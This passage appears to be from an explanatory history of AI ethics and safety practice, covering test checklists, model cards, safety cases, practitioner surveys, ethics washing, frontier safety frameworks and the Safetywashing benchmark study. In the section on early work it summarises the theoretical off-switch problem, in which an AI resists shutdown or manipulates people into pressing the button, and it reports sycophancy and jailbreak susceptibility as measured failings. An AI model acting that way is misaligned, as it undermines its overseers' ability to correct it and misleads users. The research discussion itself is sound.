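The company's section scores average 3, but its ML Test Score is 0.5. Breck and colleagues interpret a score above 0 and up to 1 as a sign of possible "serious holes in reliability". Automating all seven data tests would leave the score at 0.5, because the monitoring section would still be at 0.5. If the company instead automated three monitoring tests, including the one it now runs by hand, that section and the overall score would both rise to 3. Breck and colleagues call a system that scores above 2 and up to 3 "reasonably tested", and consider a score above 3 appropriate for critical systems.

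Taking the minimum section score makes sense because strength in one section does not make up for weakness in another. If a hospital replaces its scanner, a monitoring test that compares incoming images with the expected ones might detect that the new images look different, but careful work on the training data will not. Breck and colleagues acknowledge the drawback that an engineer can do a lot of useful work without raising the score.

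A high score is also mainly evidence of reliability. One test covers privacy and another checks whether the model works for different groups of people, but most of the rest check that the system does what its builders intended. The classifier could get full marks while a patient with a collapsed lung waited at the bottom of the queue, because none of the 28 tests checks how people will act on a correct prediction.

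Breck and colleagues assessed 36 teams at Google in structured interviews. No test was in use at more than 80% of the teams, but for most tests, at least half the teams had taken some steps. One team discovered that the thousand lines of code that produced its model's inputs had no tests. Another said its speech system could not be biased because "we just get vectors of numbers". When the interviewers asked whether the system worked for speakers of African American Vernacular English, the team paused for a long time and agreed to look into it.

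Teams' choice of tests evidently depended at least as much on convenience as on how important they thought the tests were. The test that Breck and colleagues considered perhaps the most important was among the least used. It checks that a model receives the same inputs in service as it did in training, which can fail because companies often use different code for the two. Many teams had had this problem, but testing for it is difficult. By contrast, many teams tested new models on a small share of traffic first, usually because their release software made it easy. One team without such software had done this once and said it would never do it again.

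These findings describe Google at one time, and it had more money and expertise than almost any other company. They do not show how quickly its teams improved afterwards. The checklist remained in use, and *SmartChoices* (2023) reports that the developers of another machine learning service used it to grade their own system.

### Model cards

A company that buys or downloads a model usually did not build it and may not know what it is suitable for. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), a paper by a Google-led team, proposed that every released model come with a "model card", a document of one or two pages. The card's nine sections cover the model's basic details, its intended use, the factors that may affect its performance, the measures used, the evaluation data, the training data, the results, ethical considerations, and caveats.

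The section on intended use also lists out-of-scope uses. The card for the pneumonia classifier could have included a warning to doctors not to use it to decide on antibiotics. Developers should also break down the results by group and by combinations of groups, as team member Timnit Gebru had done with Joy Buolamwini in *Gender Shades*.

In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) measured how widely model cards were used as documentation on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. In October 2022, 32,111 of the site's 74,970 models (43%) had a card, and these models accounted for 90.5% of downloads.

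The cards were often thin. Three quarters (74.3%) described how the developers had trained the model, but only 17.4% had a section on limitations and 15.4% one on evaluation. Only about 7% of all the models on the site therefore came with a statement of their limitations:

$$\frac{0.174 \times 32{,}111}{74{,}970} \approx 0.075$$

Cards for the 100 most downloaded models discussed limitations more often, in 39% of cases. Effort alone does not seem to explain the gaps, since a Hugging Face employee who wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models spent only about 40 minutes on each. However, many Hugging Face users are hobbyists and students, so these figures are only a rough guide to what companies did.

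### Standards and safety cases

Carmakers already had a standard for electronic faults, ISO 26262, but a self-driving car can be dangerous even when nothing has failed. Leveson had made the same point about missile silos. ISO 21448, published provisionally in 2019 and as a full standard in 2022, covers such hazards in cars, including a sensor that cannot cope with low sun and a driver who misuses the system in a predictable way.

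In April 2020 the American safety organisation UL published UL 4600, a standard that calls for developers of autonomous vehicles to produce a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. British regulators had long required safety cases from industries such as offshore oil.

A developer that claims its car will not hit people who cross a city street away from a crosswalk would have to divide that claim into smaller ones, for example that the sensors detect a person far enough away at night, that the software keeps track of them even when it cannot classify them with confidence, and that the car can stop in the distance left. Each smaller claim needs its own evidence, such as recorded drives, simulations or braking tests. A reviewer can challenge a specific claim by asking whether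 anyone tested a person pushing a bicycle. The Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe would have failed the claim about tracking.

A safety case also doesn't require hundreds of millions of test miles. But the developer writes it and has every reason to find it convincing, so its value depends heavily on the reviewer. UL 4600 lists many hazards to consider but sets no pass mark, and following it was voluntary. Both standards came too late to change much in the 2010s, though they show that engineers had by then agreed on what was missing.

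### What staff reported

*Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports on interviews about fairness with 35 people who built commercial AI products, from 25 teams at ten large companies, followed by a broader survey of 267 practitioners. Of those surveyed, 21% said their team prioritised fairness "a lot" or "a great deal", and 36% said "not at all".

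In a survey by Holstein and colleagues, 49% of the respondents asked whether their team had found possible fairness problems in its products said yes. Of the others, 80% suspected they had missed some. Teams usually looked for security risks in advance, but reacted to fairness problems after customers complained. One engineer said that you find out about fairness problems "if someone raises hell online".

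The interviews also suggest why so much published research had little effect on products. Researchers had mostly designed algorithms to correct for bias in a fixed set of data, whereas most of the practitioners thought collecting better data was the best remedy. Many methods for detecting bias also required each user's race or sex, which companies often did not know and sometimes could not legally ask for.

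Holstein and colleagues recruited some of their interviewees from teams whose products had already received bad press, and distributed their survey through contacts. They think the participants may have been unusually motivated as a result. If so, fairness was probably an even lower priority elsewhere.

Companies were no further along in protecting machine learning models from attack. Kumar, Nyström and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed a developer and a security specialist at each of 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020). Of the 25 organisations that gave a clear answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to protect their machine learning systems. (The paper's introduction gives the figure as 25 of 28, apparently by including three government bodies that gave no clear answer.) All 28 called AI security important, but only six were ready to assign staff to it.

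Companies also worried about different attacks than researchers did. When asked which attack would hurt them most, ten organisations chose data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the data a model learns from, and only two chose adversarial examples, the subject of most research on robustness. Kumar and colleagues suggest that Microsoft's chatbot Tay had made poisoning memorable. Many security analysts also assumed that free software from companies like Google and Facebook was already protected against such attacks.

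The sample had no startups and consisted mostly of organisations in fields such as cybersecurity, health care and government, which should have been better prepared than most. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) cites a similar finding from a study with 72 participants, in which practitioners had little awareness of these threats because they put making the product work first. However, *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) cites interviews that found evidence of rudimentary attacks on systems in use.

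In late 2019, Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners at 19 organisations for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020). The practitioners' work included "responsible AI", mostly fairness and accountability. Eleven did this work in their own time, outside their official jobs, and 14 worked on it alone. Some said the subject was taboo at their company.

Most employees who described their companies' practices said the companies acted only under outside pressure, especially from the press. Some employees got attention in meetings by asking what would happen if ProPublica found out. Several companies set up a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in a model that was about to go into use. A few organisations had gone further and reviewed their systems before release, often with their lawyers' help.

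Rakova and colleagues found their interviewees through contacts, so 11 in 26 is not an estimate for the industry. But the interviewees were already doing the work, and many still had no official time for it. One recommendation from a workshop where the researchers presented early results was to give people at every level the power to veto, which suggests that such power was rare.

In 2019 the consultancy McKinsey asked companies which risks from AI they were working to reduce. According to Stanford's AI Index for that year, 19% of large companies said they were addressing the risk of algorithms they could not explain, and 13% said they were addressing risks to fairness. The answers were self-reported, so the true figures may have been lower.

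### The charge of ethics washing

Critics concluded that many companies had published principles to protect their reputations or prevent regulation, a suspicion that Jobin and colleagues mentioned as early as 2019. The standard example became Google's ethics council, a group of outside experts announced in March 2019. Employees soon petitioned against one member, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigration. Google dissolved the council in early April, little more than a week after announcing it. Google's *AI Principles 1-Year Progress Update* (2019) nevertheless describes regular consultation with outside experts.

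The council's collapse shows how easily a company could abandon an advisory body it had created. It is weaker evidence that the council was a sham, since the council never had a chance to do anything. A dispute in December 2020 was more damaging because it involved Gebru, who had been working on AI ethics at Google as co-leader of its ethical AI team. She left after a conflict over a paper on the risks of large language models. She said Google had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation.

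Brent Mittelstadt made a more general criticism in *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019). He wrote that many AI guidelines resemble the principles of medical ethics, which work because doctors share the aim of helping the patient, have a long professional tradition, know from experience how to apply the principles, and can lose their licence. He argued that AI developers had no equivalent of these conditions. On this view, a company can be sincere about its principles and still not change, because nothing connects the principles to its decisions.

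In *Owning Ethics* (2019), Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd studied the people responsible for ethics at technology companies. They argue that these employees have to work within the industry's assumptions, such as that talented engineers can judge ethical questions themselves, that problems have technical solutions, and that the market limits what a company can do. Ethics then tends to become whatever fits those assumptions. The interviews by Rakova and colleagues support this, since many of their participants struggled to show the value of their work by the measures their employers used.

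One reply is that principles are an early stage. Rakova and colleagues compare responsible AI with corporate privacy, which also began with statements and new job titles. Research on privacy found that companies changed when they faced outside pressure and also had internal specialists who had the board's attention. The comparison is reasonable, but Rakova and colleagues use it partly to warn about processes that cost money and change only appearances.

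Some companies changed their products or gave up business. Google decided in 2018 not to renew its Maven contract. Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini repeated the *Gender Shades* audit in *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and found that all three companies in the first audit had released new versions of their systems. Error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Amazon's system, which the first audit had not covered, misclassified 31% of darker-skinned women, although Amazon had helped to found the Partnership on AI.

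Both changes followed public pressure on a particular product or contract, and Amazon's result suggests that general commitments did much less. The charge of ethics washing therefore seems fair for many of the principles, but it fits the engineering methods badly, because they took real work and attracted little publicity.

### Company practice in 2026

The companies that build the most capable models now publish frontier safety frameworks, a practice Anthropic began in 2023. In a typical framework, the company names a dangerous ability and sets out what it must do if a model acquires it. For example, if tests show that a model could substantially help someone make a biological weapon, the company might have to add specified safeguards before releasing it. This is closer to a rule than a principle such as "be built and tested for safety" is, although the company writes the rule and usually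 runs the tests.

According to Silva and Oduro, the frameworks focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control. Most have no threshold for discrimination. Two exceptions are NVIDIA, which sends cases of "unlawful discrimination at scale" to an ethics committee, and Cohere, which covers harm from ordinary use. Silva and Oduro object that companies designed the frameworks internally, without consulting the communities that AI affects.

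The emphasis has almost reversed since the 2010s. Fairness appeared in 68 of the 84 guidelines from that decade, while loss of control was a minor concern in company practice. Companies added safety in the narrow sense to their formal release procedures mainly after 2022.

Outsiders have also gained some access. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would have access much like that of employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto them. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November and covers METR and three other organisations. These organisations publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. Such arrangements partly address the charge of ethics-washing, because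 people outside the company can now report on its conduct. They are too new for anyone to know how they will work when a report threatens a release.

Most companies that use AI do not build frontier models, and their practices have changed less visibly. *It Comes in Notebooks* (2026) still contrasts what checklists like the ML Test Score prescribe with what practitioners do when they turn a prototype into a product. Stanford's AI Index for 2025 cites another McKinsey survey, in which 64% of respondents named inaccuracy as a risk, 63% regulatory compliance and 60% cybersecurity. Not all of those organisations were actively working to reduce the risks they named.

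## Arguments that the concern was premature, misdirected or too narrow

The charge of ethics washing was about companies' conduct, but other critics thought the concerns themselves were mistaken. They argued that advanced AI was too distant to worry about, that researchers were studying the wrong harms, or that safety research mostly made AI more capable.

### Overpopulation on Mars

In February 2015, a month after the Puerto Rico letter, a journalist asked Andrew Ng about the dangers of superintelligent machines. Ng was chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu and had sat on the AAAI panel in 2009. He said in Splinter's *The case against killer robots* that he did not work on the problem for the same reason he did not work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". He said people might one day live on Mars and die from pollution there, but it was "just not productive to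 work on that right now".

Ng claimed that dangerous AI is far off, perhaps by hundreds or thousands of years, and that nobody can do anything useful about it yet. Either claim could be true without the other. For example, engineers build dams to withstand floods that may not come for a thousand years, and doctors may have no treatment for a disease that will kill a patient next month.

For the first claim, Ng pointed to machine translation. Programs had processed far more Chinese and English text than anyone could read in a lifetime, yet they translated much worse than people did. He concluded that people learn very differently and that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. That was a fair inference about how efficiently machines learned in 2015, but it didn't show how long it would take to find better algorithms, or whether more data and computing power could make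 up for the inefficiency.

In *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity* (2016), Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, traced much of the public alarm to Nick Bostrom and countered it with a survey asking AAAI fellows when they expected superintelligence. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 replied, a response rate of 41%. None expected it within 10 years, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% in more than 25 years, and 25% never. Etzioni considered anything over 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon", and so not a threat.

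In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell (2016) replied that the survey had not asked about threats. Russell had answered the survey's question with "more than 25 years" and was still worried. In Bostrom's survey, more than half of the highly cited researchers who responded gave at least a 15% chance that the effect of human-level AI would be bad or catastrophic. Etzioni had also complained that pessimists overlook the benefits of AI, such as fewer medical errors. Dafoe and Russell compared this to accusing engineers who study reactor meltdowns of overlooking cheap electricity.

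Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous AAAI fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, but he maintained that claims about risk should rest on data and that he had supplied some. His data were about when superintelligence would arrive, and a late date implies "no threat" only if people can safely ignore any danger more than 25 years away. Few would accept that premise about climate change.

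The roboticist Rodney Brooks complained of "hysteria" in *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI* (2017). He counted AI with "values different from ours" among the "fears of things that are not going to happen", in a passage that Boing Boing (2017) reprinted. One of his reasons was that people who see a machine do a task well assume it can do related tasks, as a person usually could, when it may not be able to. Another was that people underestimate how long it takes to put an invention into wide use. These are good reasons to doubt a forecast of rapid change, but they don't show that a system with the wrong goals would be harmless once deployed.

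### The forecasts in late 2026

In 2016 Etzioni judged AI's abilities by an eighth-grade science exam, telling Inverse that no program in a public contest had scored above 60%, even on the multiple-choice questions alone. Three years later his institute's system, Aristo, correctly answered more than 90% of the multiple-choice questions that had no diagrams. METR found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that by November 2026 the best public models had about a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. But the same month, the research group Epoch AI reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six recent models met the standard it expects of its employees on any task drawn from its own work.

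Brooks has been more accurate, mainly because he made predictions about physical machines and attached dates to them. In January 2018 he predicted that no robot would help elderly people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, before 2028. In his review of his record, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he writes that nobody has yet reliably demonstrated even one of these tasks. He also predicted that driverless taxis would not operate in 50 large American cities before 2028. Waymo, the market leader, served five major cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026.

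Brooks is judging his own forecasts, and he sometimes adjusts the terms. He does not regard Waymo's cars as truly driverless, because remote staff can give them commands. He counts them anyway for the 50-city prediction, which makes it harder for him to be right. But he generally claims credit when a technology arrives in a different form from the one its promoters promised. The forecasts he got right are also about robots, whereas much of the progress that alarmed people after 2022 was in software.

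Nobody has built a superintelligence, and the 25 years in Etzioni's survey end in 2041, so most of his respondents may still be right. But Ng's "hundreds of years" now looks much too long. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, the researcher Ege Erdil, who expects a longer wait than many others, gave 2040 as his median estimate for full automation.

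Etzioni later proposed watching for warning signs, like canaries in a coal mine. According to the forum post *New article from Oren Etzioni*, his signs included fully self-driving cars, AI doctors and limited versions of the Turing test, such as working out what a pronoun refers to. He thought there would still be ample time to design off-switches when one of these appeared. However, people may not agree that a sign has appeared. Language models now routinely solve pronoun puzzles, but that did not settle the argument. Waymo carries passengers without a driver, but Brooks still objects to calling its cars driverless.

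### Whether early work could help

An older reply to the sceptics accepted that advanced AI was probably far off. The two writers of the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) expected it later than AI scientists typically did. They wanted research to begin anyway because they thought it would take several decades. If advanced AI arrives in year *T* and the safety research needs *R* years, the latest safe starting date is

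$$\text{start} = T - R$$

With *T* = 2060 and *R* = 40, researchers should have started by 2020. The reply therefore depends on *R* being large, though nobody could measure it, and on early work still being useful when the machines arrive. Ng denied that early work would still be useful then.

The best evidence against him is learning from human preferences, the 2017 method in which people compare pairs of video clips. Its lead author was Paul Christiano. A separate model, called the reward model, learns to give each clip a score *r* that predicts which one people will pick:

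$$P(\text{clip 1 preferred}) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}}$$

If the scores are 2 and 1, the model predicts that people will pick the first clip 73% of the time. When people pick the second clip more often than predicted, training moves the scores closer together. The agent then learns to behave in ways that score well. The formula doesn't require video clips, so companies could later replace them with pairs of written answers. Within about five years, work on simple simulated agents was therefore being used in chatbots with hundreds of millions of users, even though no one in 2017 knew what those chatbots would look like.

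Other early work has been less useful in practice. At about the time of Ng's interview, Nate Soares and colleagues were studying a hypothetical AI with an off-switch. As Burden and colleagues summarise the difficulty, the system will resist shutdown if it values being shut down less than carrying on, and will try to make people press the button if it values shutdown more. If its makers set the values so that it is indifferent, it has reason to gamble, because a shutdown protects it from the bad outcomes. This theoretical analysis clarified why the obvious fixes fail, but it did not produce a method that companies could use.

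Ng was therefore wrong that nobody could work productively on the problem in 2015. A weaker claim, that researchers could not tell in advance which work would be useful, is easier to defend. That is a reason to try several approaches on a modest scale, and the field was small in the 2010s.

### Harms that had already happened

Kate Crawford, who studies the social effects of technology, objected in *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem* (2016), an article in *The New York Times*, that AI was already doing harm, for instance by building racial bias into risk scores for defendants, which ProPublica had reported on a month earlier. She argued that the people most afraid of superintelligence were mostly wealthy white men, who had little to fear from existing systems and were free to worry about the distant future. In *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson added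 that technologists should not decide by themselves which risks count, because the harm an AI system does depends on the people and institutions around it.

Some people who worry about extinction have replied that it outweighs every other harm. Silva and Oduro quote Max Tegmark, who said in 2023 that once everyone is extinct "all these other issues cease to even matter". This is true, but the argument leaves out how likely each harm is, and it matters for policy only if work on one takes resources from work on another.

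Research papers show little sign that concern with safety crowded out work on ethics in the 2010s, since ethics papers still far outnumbered papers on safety in the narrow sense in 2020. From 2020 to 2025, the share of ethics papers at the ten conferences in Silva and Oduro's study rose from 4.6% to 6.0%. At the general machine learning and language conferences, however, it fell, to 4.2% in 2025. Crowding out is therefore more plausible there and in recent years than when Crawford was writing. Critics such as those in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also think speculative scenarios have drawn the attention of politicians and the press away from discrimination, privacy and workers' rights, but counts of papers don't measure that.

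A better reply to Crawford is that the two kinds of problem overlap. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone argue that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" combine four separate questions: how advanced the AI is, how soon it will have effects, how certain those effects are, and how extreme. A researcher can care about extreme harm from existing systems, or about the slow effects of today's hiring software over fifty years. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh reach a similar conclusion from the papers they reviewed, where ideas such as adversarial robustness and corrigibility (whether people can correct or stop a system) appear in work on both present and future systems, especially in reinforcement learning.

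The overlap is real for technical problems. A method that detects when a system's surroundings no longer resemble its training data could help a hospital classifier now and a much more capable system later. The overlap is weaker for the problems Crawford had in mind. To discover that a risk score treats black defendants unfairly, someone has to obtain the scores, find out what happened to the defendants, and decide which kind of error matters. Making a network more robust does none of this. Shared methods help with present harms only if researchers apply them to those harms, and the safety literature has mostly used other kinds of evidence.

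### Whose harm counts as safety

*Building the Epistemic Community of AI Safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2023) described researchers in the narrow field as a closely connected community. In Silva and Oduro's summary, shared worries about catastrophe, shared methods and overlapping funders hold the community together, and it developed mostly outside universities. The early grants fit this description well, since a few people wrote the agendas, advised the funders and received the money. The objection is that such a group can mistake its own assumptions for the whole subject.

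The community has become less closed, as most of the recent safety papers at the main machine learning conferences have no identifiable link to it. But newcomers can still adopt its definition of safety without meeting the people who chose it.

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres (2024) go further and trace the community's ideas about intelligence back to eugenics. Even if their history is right, claims about loss of control could still be true, because people can reach true conclusions from bad starting points. The history is more relevant to which harms the community notices.

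Silva and Oduro tried to measure this from the abstracts of 2,182 safety papers from 2020 to 2025. They found that 94% relied on automated metrics, such as benchmark scores. This figure alone is not very striking, since 69% of ethics papers used them too. The gap is wider for evidence from outside the laboratory:

| | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
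| Evidence from deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |
| Abstract mentions harm to people or social groups | 11.3% | 77.8% |

The share of safety papers that mentioned harm to people hardly changed as the field grew. Across topics, it ranged from 2% for interpretability to 46% for auditing, a small topic. Only eight of the 2,182 papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities.

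Part of this result comes from their definition. Silva and Oduro instructed their model to class social bias in language models as ethics unless a paper treated it mainly as a safety problem of advanced models, so a typical paper on racist chatbots could never have counted as a safety paper that discussed race. The figure for harm to people has a similar problem. Catastrophic risk or generic "harmful content" did not count as such harm by itself, so a paper on stopping a model from helping terrorists make a virus could fall among the 89% that mention none.

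Silva and Oduro acknowledge that the finding on race is "partly true by construction" and defend the definition as the one AI companies use. They also offer three measures they consider independent of it: how often safety papers mention race, where papers on race appear, and what vocabulary their abstracts use. The first is less independent than they suggest, because the rules had already excluded most work on bias from the safety class. The second is better, since 139 of the 254 papers that focused on race appeared at three ethics conferences that publish only 2.5% of the papers in the study.

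The third measure is the most convincing, because the model recorded each abstract's vocabulary separately from its class. Only three of the 254 abstracts described racial harm in the language of safety. Some of the others dealt with harm that safety measures had caused. Several teams, for example, had found that filters for toxic language work badly for speakers of African American English, and they presented this as a problem of ethics or bias. A filter that blocks one group's ordinary speech is unsuitable for a product that serves everyone, regardless of where the finding is published.

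Abstracts leave out much of what a paper contains. The study also starts in 2020, when there were few safety papers, so it supports the charge of narrowness against the field that grew after 2022. The charge fits the 2010s less well, because concern in that decade was broad and included *Gender Shades*, the dispute over COMPAS and a conference on fairness.

### Capabilities under another name

Another objection was that learning from human preferences made chatbots more useful as well as more obedient, and so may have helped speed up the development that worried its inventors. It is hard to say how much it did, since companies had a strong commercial reason to find some way of making language models follow instructions. Defenders distinguish what a system can do from how well people can direct it, and count work on the second as safety. But in practice people prefer correct, clever answers,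 so a model trained to please them also has to be good at the task.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested whether common measures of safety distinguish progress on safety from general improvements in AI. Most of them worked at the Center for AI Safety, so this is criticism from within the field. They define safetywashing as presenting general improvements as progress on safety. Companies may do this for their image, and researchers may do it to win grants or may count a paper as safety work because a famous safety team wrote it.

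Their test has three steps. They first collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and put every benchmark on the same scale. Next, they reduced each model's 12 scores to one. If *B* is the table of scores, with a row for each model, then

$$\text{capabilities score}_i = (B \cdot PC_1)_i$$

where *PC₁* is a list of 12 weights that a standard procedure, principal component analysis, chooses to spread the models out as much as possible. This single number captured about 71% of the variation between the models, because a model that did well on one benchmark tended to do well on the rest.

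Finally, they ranked the models by capability and by their result on a safety benchmark, and compared the two rankings with Spearman's correlation. With *m* models and no ties, and *dᵢ* for the difference between model *i*'s two ranks, this is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{m(m^2-1)}$$

Suppose five models rank the same on safety as on capability, except that the second and third have swapped places. Then the squared differences add up to 2, and *ρ* = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9, or 90%. Identical rankings give 100% and reversed ones −100%. The ordinary benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, and Ren and colleagues called anything below 40% low. For image models, they measured capability by accuracy on ImageNet.

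Some of their results, with all scores arranged so that higher means safer, were:

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | Recognises difficult natural photographs | 97.9% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people tend to prefer | 78.7% |
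| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions about people | 33.2% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resists prompts written to defeat its safeguards | −31.4% |
| PGD on ImageNet | Resists small deliberate changes to images | −41.8% |
| Sycophancy | Does not repeat the answer the user wants | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability, so a company could raise its scores on them by training a larger model, without doing any work on safety. But larger models do not become safer in every respect. More capable chat models scored worse on some benchmarks, because they flattered their users more and knew more that could help someone make a weapon.

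A small change in how researchers measure something can decide which side of the line it falls on. Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. One common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, so lower is better. In a simple case where a model always has confidence *c* and is right with probability *p*, it equals

$$(p-c)^2 + p(1-p)$$

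The Brier score, where lower is better, adds the calibration error to a second part that shrinks as an already fairly accurate model becomes more accurate. A model that is right 70% of the time and always 70% confident is perfectly calibrated and scores 0 + 0.21 = 0.21. One that is right 95% of the time but always 85% confident is worse calibrated, yet gets a better score of 0.01 + 0.0475 = 0.0575. Ren and colleagues found a 95.5% correlation between accuracy and calibration for language models when they measured calibration with the Brier score, but 20.1% when they used a measure based on calibration error alone.

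The test has limits, some of which Ren and colleagues point out. A low correlation does not show that a benchmark is good, since a meaningless benchmark would also have one. They did not cover interpretability because it lacked established benchmarks. They report a correlation of 62% for Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes, but with only 26 models, the usual approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 31% to 81%. The true uncertainty is larger because several models came from the same families.

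A property can also correlate highly with capabilities and still be important. People care whether a medical chatbot tells the truth, even though larger models do so more often. But truthfulness may need less special effort than problems that persist or get worse as models grow. Studies that use a correlated benchmark can still be useful if teams compare safety methods on the same model, which holds size and training data fixed. Ren and colleagues reply that researchers and companies tend to ignore such restrictions once a benchmark becomes popular.

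The two image benchmarks are the most relevant to the 2010s. PGD is a stronger, repeated version of the fast gradient sign method, and resistance to it did not rise with accuracy among the 63 models tested, all of which had adversarial training. Despite doubts about how realistic the attackers were, the largest part of that decade's robustness research was therefore measuring something that ordinary progress did not bring. By contrast, the 97.9% correlation for ImageNet-A, which tests models on difficult natural photographs, suggests that much of the reliability on such images came with better models, whether or not anyone was worried about safety. This fits the result of the rebuilt ImageNet test, where the ranking of models hardly changed.
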